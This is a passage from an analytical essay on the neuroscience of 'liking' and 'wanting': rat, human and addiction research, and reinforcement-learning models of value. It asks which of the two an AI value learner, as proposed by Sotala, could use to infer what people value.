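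### Ratings of food, touch and everyday goods

Many studies of healthy people have given contradictory results, and some researchers have doubted that liking and wanting are separate processes in humans. Pool (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, reviewed how human studies had measured them. Most used methods consistent with the animal research, but many measured wanting in much the same way as others measured liking. The review attributes much of the trouble to "expected pleasantness", which corresponds to Kahneman's predicted utility and is neither wanting nor liking in the technical sense.

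*Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Human Appetite* gives "How pleasant would it be to taste some of this food now?" as a typical question about liking, but anyone who answers it before eating is predicting how much they will like the food. People also find it easier to report liking than wanting, so they may well answer a question about wanting by saying what they expect to like. Facial reactions to food are a less useful sign of liking in adults than in babies because, as *Measuring anhedonia* explains, people learn to control and imitate these reactions as they grow up.

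How much pleasure people report can also depend on when they are asked. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) discusses questionnaires that ask patients how much they would enjoy imaginary events, such as watching a beautiful sunset. Depressed patients often report little pleasure, yet some still react with pleasure when researchers test them on the spot. The paper suggests that these patients may keep the liking reaction but no longer value it as they did, which lowers their ratings of past and future pleasures.

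Two recent drug trials tested whether the animal findings hold in healthy human volunteers. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021), 37 people took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, 40 took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, and 39 took a placebo. In a brain scanner, the volunteers rated how much they wanted and how much they liked everyday items such as candles and batteries, before and after a computer game in which they won some of the items and lost the others. Based on the animal work, the team expected amisulpride to lower only wanting and naltrexone to lower both wanting and liking.

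Neither prediction came true. Naltrexone lowered average ratings of wanting to 4.5, against 4.9 on placebo, while liking averaged 5.2 in both groups. Amisulpride had no measurable effect on either. The ratings did separate, but the opioid drug lowered wanting, which a simple reading of the animal work assigns to dopamine. The effect was also modest and only just statistically significant.

The same trial gives another reason for caution, because it did not clearly reproduce all of the group's earlier results. In the earlier study, *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, ratings of wanting and liking tracked activity in partly different areas at the front of the brain, and winning or losing an item affected the two ratings differently. The new trial found similar brain areas, though the evidence for the liking area was weaker. It did not clearly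 reproduce the different effect of winning and losing, which the researchers had meant to use to check that volunteers were distinguishing between the two questions.

Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, stayed closer to the rat experiments. Their 131 volunteers took one of the same two drugs or a placebo, then worked for real rewards, either chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. Besides collecting ratings, the team measured the effort volunteers put into squeezing a handle to raise their chances of getting the better reward, and used electrodes to record their facial reactions from the muscles used to smile and frown.

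Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting and liking, and models that left out the drugs predicted the ratings better than models that included them. People did squeeze less hard for food on the drugs, at about 75% of their maximum on amisulpride and 74% on naltrexone, compared with 80% on placebo. Neither drug clearly changed how hard they worked for a stroke on the arm. On placebo, the smile muscle was more active the more a person liked the reward as it arrived. This pattern reversed on naltrexone but not on amisulpride. The reversal was no longer significant after the standard correction for multiple tests, so it is only suggestive.

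These effects fit the animal work better than the ratings do. Blocking dopamine cut the effort people put in for food without clearly affecting their facial reactions as they drank it, and blocking opioids may have affected both. Soutschek and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which dopamine drugs altered how hard people worked for rewards but not how much they said they wanted them. This is probably because the question "how much do you want this?" measures conscious desire, which can stay the same while the motivation to work for a reward weakens. But if ratings of wanting don't measure wanting, then a study in which those ratings change, like that of Soutschek and colleagues, can't be strong evidence for or against a separation between liking and wanting.

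Research on how cues themselves attract people is also at an early stage. Some animals approach a light that signals food, and even try to eat it, instead of going to where the food will arrive. Psychologists treat this as a visible form of incentive salience. Heck (2025) reviewed studies that looked for the same behavior in humans and concluded that it exists, but that the studies differ greatly and the field badly needs validated research.

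### Music

In people, the clearest challenge to separating liking from wanting comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 healthy people levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine), and a placebo in separate sessions. Each time, the volunteers listened to their own favorite songs and ten others, rated their pleasure as they listened, and said how much of their own money they would pay for each song.

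Levodopa increased listeners' pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both. The University of Barcelona's Institute of Neuroscience, where part of the team works, reports that risperidone also made people less able to feel chills, the shivers some listeners get at the best moments of a piece. Its announcement presents the trial as a challenge to the animal findings. If dopamine served wanting alone, these drugs should have changed how much people would pay for the music but not how much they enjoyed it.

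Defenders of the separation can reply that the team's physical measure, skin conductance, rises with arousal of any kind, so a drug that makes a song more gripping might raise it without making the song more pleasant. They can also reply that enjoying a song consists partly in waiting for the chorus, and a listener may be unable to separate the waiting from the enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson noted that levodopa doesn't usually produce euphoria, which suggests that it changes how people respond to a song and doesn't add pleasure of its own. None of these replies explains away the ratings, because the volunteers said they enjoyed the music more on levodopa and less on risperidone.

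A smaller study provides weak evidence the other way. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* describes scans of 15 people given a tracer that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor. Less of the tracer attached in the striatum during music than during silence, a sign that the music released dopamine. But the amount attached did not correlate with how much more pleasant people found the original piece than a deliberately spoiled version. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real correlation. Unlike Ferreri and colleagues' trial, it also can't show what dopamine does, because the researchers did not change anyone's dopamine.

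### What a value learner could rely on

The secure part of the separation is between the pull towards a reward and the pleasure reaction to it, and the best evidence comes from animals eating sweet things. That evidence comes from experiments that removed, blocked or added dopamine, and the finding survived a dispute between laboratories. Drug users and Parkinson's patients provide reasonable evidence that something similar is true of people. A system that learns from behavior could therefore safely draw one conclusion from this work, that how hard and how often somebody pursues a thing doesn't establish how much she enjoys it. This matters most where cues or drugs cause much of the behavior.

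An AI assistant could not rely on a simple method to tell wanting from liking. Asking people to rate each one separately does not reliably measure the two quantities that the rat experiments distinguish, and for goods like candles and batteries the two ratings are close together anyway. Measuring brain chemistry would not solve the problem, since neither dopamine nor opioids correspond neatly to one rating in the human trials. If Anna rated her scrolling 7 for wanting and 3 for liking, the assistant would learn something about her opinion of it, but could not tell how much of the 7 was an urge and how much was a hope.

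The evidence is also thinnest for abstract values such as autonomy, since nobody has a taste-reactivity test for those. Music is closer to such values than sugar water is, and the one music experiment that altered dopamine directly changed pleasure and motivation in the same direction. Anna's piano may therefore be a harder case for the theory than her phone. Her liking and wanting clearly differ in everyday terms, but the experiments give little idea whether her enjoyment of playing depends on the same system that fails to get her to sit down.

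## Which of the two does the brain's value function track?

Sotala defines human values by the brain's value function, which estimates future reward, and tells the value learner to look for liking. These choices are consistent only if the brain expresses that estimate as liking. If the brain expresses it as wanting, a learner that looks for liking will miss what makes something a value under his definition. He concedes a partial mismatch, but it may be larger than he allows, because most researchers who have modeled liking and wanting mathematically in reinforcement learning place wanting closer to the value function.

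### Wanting as expected reward

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation s satisfies

V(s) = r + γV(s')

Here r is the reward on the next step and s' is the situation that step leads to. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If chance affects what happens, the right-hand side is an average.

Suppose a rat stands in a corridor four steps from some sugar. The last step brings a reward of 1, the other steps bring nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One step from the sugar, the value is 1. It is 0.9 at two steps, 0.81 at three, and about 0.73 at the start. So the start has a fairly high value, although nothing pleasant happens there.

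The rat has to learn these numbers. In temporal difference learning, a standard method, the learner corrects its estimate after each step using the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A positive δ means the step went better than the learner expected, so it raises V(s), and a negative δ lowers it. Many recordings from dopamine cells fit the idea that their firing carries δ.

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003) proposed in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* that wanting is the expected future reward, V. In their model, dopamine both trains these values and biases the animal towards steps with a high δ. They applied the model to an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, in which rats ran down a corridor for sugar water. Drugs that blocked dopamine or quietened the dopamine cells made the rats run much more slowly, but the rats drank normal amounts when placed next to the bottle.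 The model represents the drug as a constant subtracted from δ, which makes the simulated rat less likely to accept each step towards the goal, so it slows down too.

The model also explains a delayed effect. Rats on a low dose of the dopamine blocker pimozide ran normally on the first day of testing. A week later they became slower with each run, much as rats do when the food is no longer there. In the model, the drug slightly reduces δ every time the rat reaches the food, so the learned values gradually decay. But the model treats running to the sugar and drinking it as the same kind of action, so without an extra assumption it can't explain why the drugs affected only the running.

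If McClure and colleagues are right, Sotala's definition points to wanting, even though his criterion is liking. A defender could reply that V is only a forecast of r, and that liking corresponds most naturally to r. Wanting would then be a forecast of liking, and the criterion would check that forecast against the outcome, which seems sensible. McClure and colleagues don't say this, since they describe r only as a measure of the utility received.

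The reply also makes it hard to explain how wanting can last without liking. Every disappointing night on the video app should give Anna a negative δ and lower the value of opening it, so after several hundred nights she should have stopped. Either the app still gives her some reward that she doesn't enjoy, or wanting involves more than a learned forecast.

### Wanting a taste that was only ever disgusting

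The clearest evidence that wanting involves more than learned value comes from experiments with rats and salt. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (2009), Tindell, Smith and colleagues report that the brain can recompute wanting for a cue even when the animal has never liked the outcome it predicts. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes how rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater, another came before sugar, and a third predicted nothing. Cells in the ventral pallidum, a region that handles reward, fired strongly only to the sugar tone.

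The experimenters then gave the rats injections that produce a severe need for salt, a state these animals had never been in. They played the tones again without letting the rats taste anything. The cells now fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt as to the tone for sugar. Their response to the other two tones did not increase.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed the same change in behavior. (This is Mike Robinson, not the co-author of the 2024 addiction review.) In each trial, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, then a salt solution as concentrated as the Dead Sea ran into the rat's mouth through a tube. The 12 rats quickly learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters induced a need for salt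 overnight and presented the lever alone.

The rats went up to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they ignored a lever that predicted nothing. Some days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever had lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

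A value stored from experience couldn't have changed like this, because all the rats' experience of the salt was bad. Their brains must have combined their knowledge that the lever meant a salty taste with their current need for salt.

The experiment is weaker evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. Before tasting any salt, more than 80% of the rats made liking reactions at the lever. When the solution reached their mouths, they made about six times as many such reactions. So the rats wanted something they had never liked before, but they liked it once they needed it. The salt result fits Sotala's claim that affect changes with the body's state, but it gives him no reason to prefer liking to wanting.

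### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues represent the body's state with a factor κ (kappa). Writing W for wanting, their model has two versions:

W(s) = κr + γV(s')

W(s) = r + log κ + γV(s')

If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and both versions reduce to the ordinary value function. Hunger or a drug that excites the dopamine system raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt makes the salt lever attractive without affecting the sugar lever.

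The salt case requires the second version. If the learned reward of the strong solution is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, then, ignoring later rewards, multiplying gives −6.5, so a rat that needed salt would avoid the lever even more than before. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives 0.3, which makes the lever mildly attractive.

A negative κ would also flip the sign, but it would reverse the order within a group. Of three strengths of salt solution, the one rats minded least would become the one they wanted least. Adding the same amount to all three values keeps them in order.

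A model with two versions and an adjustable factor can describe many results after the fact, and Zhang and colleagues say that the situation determines which version applies. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes another approach to salt appetite, which extends a standard learning model with a measure of how far the body is from its healthy balance. This ties the change in value to something scientists can measure separately.

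The κ model does make one informative prediction, about rats that learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. The second cue comes right before the reward, so the wanting for it is κr, while the wanting for the first cue stays at γr. Raising κ should therefore strengthen the response to the second cue most. The team gave some rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month for lasting changes in the brain. They then recorded from the ventral pallidum, with and without a fresh dose of the drug. Both the lasting changes and the fresh dose increased firing mainly to the second cue. They did not selectively increase firing to the first cue, which predicts the sugar earliest, or to the sugar itself, which is what the rats like.

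In this model, wanting (W) is the value function as modified by the animal's present state. The stored values don't change, so a rat can want something more without expecting to like it more. This makes it unclear which quantity Sotala means by "value function". The stored values fit the textbook definition, but only W changes with bodily state, as he requires.

There may also be more than one set of stored values. Zhang and colleagues assume that cue-triggered wanting, habits and deliberate predictions are three systems working in parallel. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. The lever's appeal apparently changed at once, while the rats' more deliberate choices still relied on how disgusting salt had tasted before. Sotala lists the possibility of several learning mechanisms among the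 shortcomings of his framework. If there are several, "the brain's value function" could refer to several estimates that sometimes differ.

### Liking as a quick first estimate

Campero's (2024) *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* lists a proposal that makes the opposite assignment. Many learning systems have a critic, which estimates how good situations are, and an actor, which chooses what to do. In this proposal, liking is the critic and determines value, while wanting is the actor. That would fit Sotala's view, but Campero was collecting proposals about what might make experiences pleasant or painful, and the report does not test this one.

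In Dayan's account, liking helps the brain estimate value but is not the value itself. An animal needs to know how nourishing a meal was, but digestion takes a long time, and by then the animal has done many other things. Ordinary temporal difference learning passes this information back slowly, from each moment to the one before. Taste allows an immediate guess, since sweet things usually contain energy, and Dayan suggests that liking is this guess.

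A guess that simply counted as extra reward would cause trouble. For example, a simulated cyclist that received rewards for heading towards its goal learned to ride in tiny circles, which earned it the same reward over and over. Andrew Ng and colleagues solved this problem in 1999 with *potential-based shaping*. Each situation gets a potential Φ (phi), a hint about how good it is, and each step from s to s' earns a bonus

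F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The learner gets credit for entering a promising situation and gives the credit back on leaving it, so going round in circles gains nothing.

Suppose eating has three stages: seeing food, tasting it and digesting it. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for tasting and 0 for the other stages. Real food gives a reward of 10 on the step from tasting to digesting. A sweetener tastes the same but gives no reward.

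| Step | Bonus F | Real food, reward plus bonus | Sweetener, reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| From seeing to tasting | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| From tasting to digesting | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Discounted total | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 |

Without shaping, real food is also worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start, and the sweetener is worth 0. So the bonuses change when the credit arrives but don't change the totals. The potential for tasting enters the total twice, as +0.9 × 10 on the first step and as 0.9 × (−10) on the second, and the two cancel. If the starting stage also had a potential, every total from there would shift by the same amount, so the best choice would stay the same.

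A learner that counted only the taste would value the sweetener at 9, the same as real food, but one that continued to the end would correct the mistake. Dayan simulated this over many meals with three invented flavors. A very sweet flavor with no nutrition quickly became attractive, then fell to a value of zero. A nutritious flavor that was not sweet gained value slowly and ended up highest. A moderately sweet, moderately nutritious flavor reached its correct value almost at once. He knew of no experiment that had compared three flavors in this way, so these results are predictions.

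Dayan identifies liking with the change in potential, not the potential itself, and compares it to a loan that wanting has to repay. His version has no discounting, so the change is Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is 10 at the first taste, compared with 9 in the example with discounting. The potential should stay high until the signal from the stomach arrives.

If liking were always the change in potential, the drop of 10 at digestion should feel as bad as the first taste felt good, but people don't generally suffer when they digest a good meal. Perhaps only changes that come from the senses produce a feeling, or the potential fades over many minutes. In Dayan's simulation of a fading potential, the animal still learned the right value in the end, after a temporary dip.

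Experiments that separate taste from nutrition broadly support this account. When an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another directly into its stomach, what reaches the gut largely determines how much the animal comes to consume. Taste also has an early effect. The sweetener sucralose and ordinary sugar released the same amount of dopamine in one part of the striatum, as expected if a sweet taste provides provisional credit. Fructose fits the account less well. It can be sweeter than glucose and the body can use it, yet it apparently doesn't produce the later signal from the gut.

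Liking is also slow to correct. Illness after a meal can make a taste disgusting, and nourishment makes a food somewhat tastier, but nourishment increases wanting much more. So liking, as a first estimate of a food's value, can stay wrong after the animal has learned what the food is worth.

For Sotala, this suggests that the brain's value function tracks long-run worth, which goes with wanting, and that liking provides an early hint. A value learner that relied on liking would use the hint and ignore the result. However, the result here is nutrition, or its past contribution to survival. Someone on a diet may choose the sweetener because it has no calories, so her liking for the taste is better evidence of what she is after than her gut's final response. Dayan's account therefore weakens both the link between liking and the value function and the idea that the value function defines what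 people value.

Dayan extends the account beyond food to pictures. He and Aenne Brielmann suggest that people like a picture when seeing it improves how well their visual system processes what they are likely to see next. Dayan says it is less clear how, or whether, the brain computes an equivalent of wanting for pictures. Anna's piano playing is probably more like looking at pictures than eating, and if so, no later signal like digestion corrects her pleasure.

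### Liking as one input to decisions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also separates liking from the signal that drives decisions, but he thinks liking feeds directly into that signal. He calls the signal *valence* and treats it as a property of thoughts. If the thought of fetching a sweater has positive valence, the thought persists and the person tends to act on it. Valence in this sense is closer to wanting than to pleasure, which he calls *hedonic tone*.

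In Byrnes's model, valence is a weighted average of the brain's learned guess, which serves as the value function, and hedonic tone. If Anna is cold on the sofa, the thought of going upstairs for a sweater may have a learned guess of +6 and a hedonic tone of −2, since the stairs are unpleasant. With equal weights the valence is +2, so she goes. He uses the sweater as an example of wanting without liking, and the wanting here isn't compulsive.

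The weights on hedonic tone and the learned guess vary. Hedonic tone dominates when someone drinks after a long thirst, and the guess moves towards it. When she is working on a math problem in her head, the guess dominates, and each later guess corrects the earlier ones, as in temporal difference learning. A pleasant massage therefore trains the value function, and the idea of a massage seems attractive the next week because it has much in common with the experience of having one.

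This gives liking a more important role than Dayan's account does. Liking is one of the main signals that train the value function, so a value learned without any pleasure would be unusual. But the function retains what it learned after the pleasure has gone, and it also learns from its own later estimates. An AI system meant to learn the brain's value function would need to learn these estimates, and data on liking would capture only part of them.

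Byrnes also points out that hedonic tone belongs to a moment, while people say that they like whole activities. Someone who likes golf spends part of the day driving to the course and looking for the ball. A value learner that aimed at what people like would have to decide which moments, and how many, must be pleasant for golf to count as liked. Byrnes doesn't claim to know what people mean when they say they like an activity. He also estimated about a 30% chance that he would come to consider the model importantly wrong within a year or two.

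### The pleasure of having and the pleasure of thinking about it

In most of Sotala's examples, the affect is anticipatory. It resembles wanting in that it comes before the thing itself, and liking in that it feels pleasant or unpleasant.

Anticipatory affect is a much better candidate for the value function than the pleasure of having something, because value and anticipatory affect both concern what is still to come. Anticipatory affect can also change with the body's state, as the salt experiments suggest. The rats' disgust at the lever turned into signs of liking before they had tasted the salt again. This looks like an animal counterpart of anticipatory affect, though nobody knows whether the rats felt anything. Berridge accepts that cues can trigger some liking as well as wanting. Byrnes goes further and thinks that a thought alone, such as the thought that other people admire you,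 can produce real pleasure. On his view, some anticipatory affect would be liking in the full sense.

Research on people suggests that such feelings depend on more than value. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, had 101 people choose repeatedly between pairs of images that won or lost them up to $5. On some rounds the participants rated their feelings after choosing but before seeing the result, and on others after seeing it. Their feelings depended on the reward, how it compared with what they had expected, and how it compared with what the other image would have given them. So winning $2 feels worse if the other image would have paid $5, even though the $2 is worth the same. A system that inferred values from these feelings would have to remove the effect of the comparisons.

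The same research partly supports Sotala. Across three tasks, participants preferred options that had made them feel better, beyond their preference for options that had paid more. So feelings help determine what people learn to choose, as he and Byrnes both suppose. But participants rated how they felt at that moment during a gambling task, not how much they liked a particular thing.

Sotala therefore has to choose between the two meanings of affect. If he means the pleasure of having something, he can rely on the experiments that separate liking from wanting, but he loses the connection with the value function, and his value learner would be open to mistakes like the one about the sweetener. If he means anticipatory affect, his definition and his criterion fit together, but he can no longer rely on the rat experiments. They separated wanting from the response to a taste already in the mouth,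 not from the pleasant feeling of looking forward to something, and in the salt experiment wanting and that feeling appeared together.

Anticipatory affect also reflects people's mistaken forecasts. Suppose a man dreads every party he agrees to go to but nearly always enjoys himself once he is there. Parties easily meet the liking criterion, but his feelings beforehand suggest that he disvalues them. If his dread doesn't fade with experience, a system that learned only from how he feels when he thinks about parties would help him stay at home.

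## Is wanting without liking a form of compulsion?

Sotala's third step compares wanting without liking to an undesired compulsion. Drug addiction makes the comparison plausible. Some people keep taking a drug after losing their job and family because of it, even though they no longer expect to enjoy it. If wanting without liking were always like this, a value learner could safely ignore it. But researchers disagree about why people with addictions keep taking drugs, and much wanting without liking is far milder than addiction.

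### Incentive sensitization

Incentive-sensitization theory, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 1993, best fits Sotala's comparison. In sensitization, the reverse of tolerance, a drug's effect grows with repeated use. In the 1980s, researchers found that repeated, spaced doses of amphetamine or cocaine made rats more and more active and made their brains release more dopamine. The change lasted for months or years after the last dose.

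At first, neither Robinson nor Berridge thought this had much to do with addiction. If dopamine produced pleasure, as they then believed, a sensitized user should enjoy the drug more and need less of it, which isn't what happens in addiction. But if dopamine drives only wanting, as Berridge's rat experiments suggested, a sensitized user will want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more.

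The wanting comes in bursts. In their thirty-year review, Robinson and Berridge explain that the sensitized system overreacts to drug cues and vivid thoughts of the drug, especially under stress. Surroundings can also suppress the wanting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

The theory applies only to vulnerable people, who are a minority of users. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, but under 4% of people who take prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. Many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge think many of them never became strongly sensitized.

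Robinson and Berridge's theory also doesn't require liking to fall. It claims only that wanting grows out of proportion to liking. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more and more, but their liking for it stayed high and stable. The philosopher Hanna Pickard objected in 2020 that few studies had looked for a loss of pleasure in drug users, and that those few didn't seem to find one. Robinson and Berridge agree with her about the evidence and accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a graph in their 1993 paper showed liking going down.

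This clarification weakens Sotala's comparison. Robinson and Berridge suspect that some addicted people enjoy their drug as much as ever, that others enjoy it slightly less, and that only a few get no significant pleasure from it. If they are right, addiction usually means wanting a drug far more than liking it, and a filter that admits any value with a liking component would let most addictive drinking through.

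Wanting can separate completely from liking, at least in rats. In one experiment, whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave mildly painful shocks, researchers stimulated its amygdala, a region that can drive the wanting system. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it, even climbing over a barrier to do so, although stimulating this region doesn't make things more pleasant. Robinson and Berridge treat this as proof that wanting can become independent of liking, and think the same may happen in a few extreme human addictions.

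People with untreated Parkinson's disease are less likely than others to misuse drugs or develop a behavioural addiction such as compulsive gambling. But medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly can give patients strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex. By one estimate, this happens to up to 45% of them. Some patients also come to crave levodopa, another Parkinson's medicine, and take much more than their doctor prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. It is unusually clear in these cases that the wanting comes from the medicine. If a retired teacher who had never gambled started visiting a casino every day after a change of prescription, an assistant would be wrong to conclude that he had come to like gambling.

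### Does the theory cover heroin?

Most of the original evidence came from amphetamine and cocaine, which act on dopamine directly. Critics argue that opioids work differently. In one brain-scan study, 50 mg of heroin made addicted people euphoric but had no measurable effect on dopamine in the striatum. That fits the claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, but it is harder to explain if drugs sensitize people by raising dopamine.

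Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the volunteers had used heroin for about a decade, were taking methadone, and were scanned only 24 hours after their last dose. Animal studies suggest that tolerance hides sensitization that soon after drug use. The scans are also insensitive to changes in dopamine. Morphine changed the signal by only 8–9% in healthy people who had used opioids but weren't dependent on them, even though a change of that size may reflect a roughly fivefold rise in dopamine.

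They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory, and that no study has shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in people. They rely partly on evidence that pictures and other reminders of opioids trigger craving and activate reward regions in users' brains. This supports the claim that such reminders make users want the drug, but it is weaker evidence that repeated exposure sensitized them as the theory describes.

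### A behavioural addiction

If sensitization can happen without drugs, it might also explain Anna's scrolling. Robinson and Berridge now think some people become sensitized through their own repeated behaviour. In *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour*, Sassover, Kushnir and Weinstein (2024) measured both wanting and liking in people with persistent trouble controlling sexual urges.

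The researchers recruited 92 people, mostly men, and used a questionnaire to identify 44 with compulsive sexual behaviour. Each person watched three one-minute erotic clips of increasing explicitness and rated from 1 to 100 how much they enjoyed each clip and how much they wanted to watch such material. The compulsive group averaged 59.5 for wanting, against 48.6 for the others. For liking, they averaged 45.8 against 41.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the compulsive group to like the clips less than the others did, but found no sign of that.

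Incentive-sensitization theory predicts higher wanting with similar liking, but these results support it only weakly. The team analysed the two ratings separately and did not test whether the 11-point gap in wanting was reliably larger than the 5-point gap in liking. Wanting and liking were also moderately correlated in both groups. The wanting ratings measure conscious desire, which poorly predicted how hard healthy volunteers would work for a reward in the drug trials.

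A larger survey, described in *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis*, gave similar results. File and colleagues asked 749 people about four kinds of substance and ten behaviours, including gambling, gaming and overeating. Wanting rose with the severity of a person's problem, while liking stayed fairly level. But the participants were imagining these activities. They rated "liking" by how they expected to feel and "wanting" by how much effort it would take to resist or stop. People with a severe problem find it hard to stop almost by definition, so the rise in wanting is less informative than it looks.

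### Habit and relief

Habit theories hold that a cue can trigger drug taking directly, without any thought of what the drug is worth. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit the cigarette automatically when he finished the apple. A value learner could infer from such behaviour only what had been rewarding in the past.

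Researchers test for habit by lowering the value of a reward, for example by letting people have their fill of it, and checking whether they still choose it. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, found 11 such tests of whether drug users, or the more dependent among them, have stronger habits. Eight found no evidence that they do. In the other three, the people who seemed to act from habit had also failed to learn the rules of the task, so they may not have been paying attention.

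Andreas Heinz and colleagues argue in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* that drug use can become more habitual without becoming compulsive. They also think Hogarth's approach separates habit from deliberate choice too sharply, because the brain areas behind the two overlap. Robinson and Berridge object to habit theories on more practical grounds, arguing that people with addictions have to find money, a dealer and often a new plan every day, which takes more ingenuity than a habit can supply. Some theorists have therefore added a "must do" quality to drug habits, but that seems to reintroduce strong motivation under another name.

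According to a second family of theories, people become addicted because each dose brings pleasure followed by an unpleasant reaction that grows with use, until they take the drug mainly to escape feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many users do this but doubt that it is the main cause of addiction. People often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is highly addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

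If an addict takes a drug for relief, her wanting it reveals a value. She wants to stop feeling terrible, and the drug is her means to that end. A value learner should respect that end and look for a better means. If liking means pleasure, the liking criterion could wrongly count taking a painkiller for a toothache as a compulsion, because the painkiller may relieve pain without giving any pleasure.

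The evidence for relief also varies between addictions. Sassover and colleagues showed 43 men an upsetting filmed interview with relatives of people killed in a terror attack. Among the men with compulsive sexual behaviour, craving for pornography fell from about 52 to 38, on a scale from 12 to 84. A relief theory would predict a rise. But the film mainly reduced the men's good mood and didn't clearly make them more anxious or upset, so the study was not a very direct test of the theory.

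### Drug use as a choice

Hogarth thinks addicted people choose drugs because they expect a lot from them, especially when they feel low. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill chose between earning points towards tobacco and towards food. Those put in a good mood chose tobacco less often than before, as expected of people who had had enough, while those whose mood the researchers managed to worsen chose it more often.

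Hogarth applies the same reasoning to animals that keep taking a drug despite electric shocks, a behavior many researchers regard as a model of compulsion. Of 15 studies that also measured how much the animals valued the drug, 11 found that the animals that persisted valued it more. This suggests that they still minded the shocks but would put up with more pain for something they wanted more. He concludes that in addicted people, bad moods raise the drug's expected value until it outweighs their job, family and health, although at other times they say they want to quit.

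On this account, wanting the drug does reveal its value to the person, but only while she is in that state. A system that learned by observing her in the evening might reach the opposite conclusion from one that observed her in the morning.

Hogarth's evidence is stronger against the habit theory than against Robinson and Berridge's theory. He infers expected value largely from what people choose and how much they say they would pay, which is a form of revealed preference. A strong pull and a high expectation of pleasure would both make someone choose tobacco, and both would weaken once the person had had enough. His tests therefore show that the choice responds to the person's current state, but not whether the pull or the expected pleasure drives it. He also objects that reactions to drug cues don't reliably increase with the severity of dependence. Robinson and Berridge cite an analysis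 of many studies in which stronger reactions to cues and stronger craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. These findings are compatible, since a person's cravings could predict when she relapses without predicting how severe her addiction is.

Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, asks why anyone would keep using a drug that is clearly ruining their life. Part of her answer, for some people, is identity. Being an addict may structure their days and supply most of their friends, so recovery threatens their sense of who they are. If they value being an addict, they have a reason to keep using the drug.

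Pickard's evidence comes mainly from people who are quitting. The psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had given up that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of that group were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" was smoking again. This was an informal study, and the people who called themselves ex-smokers may have had better reasons to expect success. Pickard's extension of the idea from people who quit to people still using drugs is a hypothesis. It would explain why people keep using drugs that have a value to them, even without much pleasure or any compulsion. An assistant that dismissed the drug use as a malfunction would not notice that the person also needed somewhere else to belong.

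These theories are compatible, and different people may use drugs for different reasons. For a value learner, the behaviour alone, however persistent, therefore isn't enough to determine whether it reflects a value.

### Being blown by the wind, and being tempted

Whether addiction is compulsive depends partly on the definition of compulsion. Aristotle's example was a person carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. Robinson and Berridge agree with their critics that drug taking is never like that, since people with addictions can sometimes resist and often choose when to take the drug. They propose a second sense, *motivational compulsion*, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". The person still chooses, but under a temptation that most people never face.

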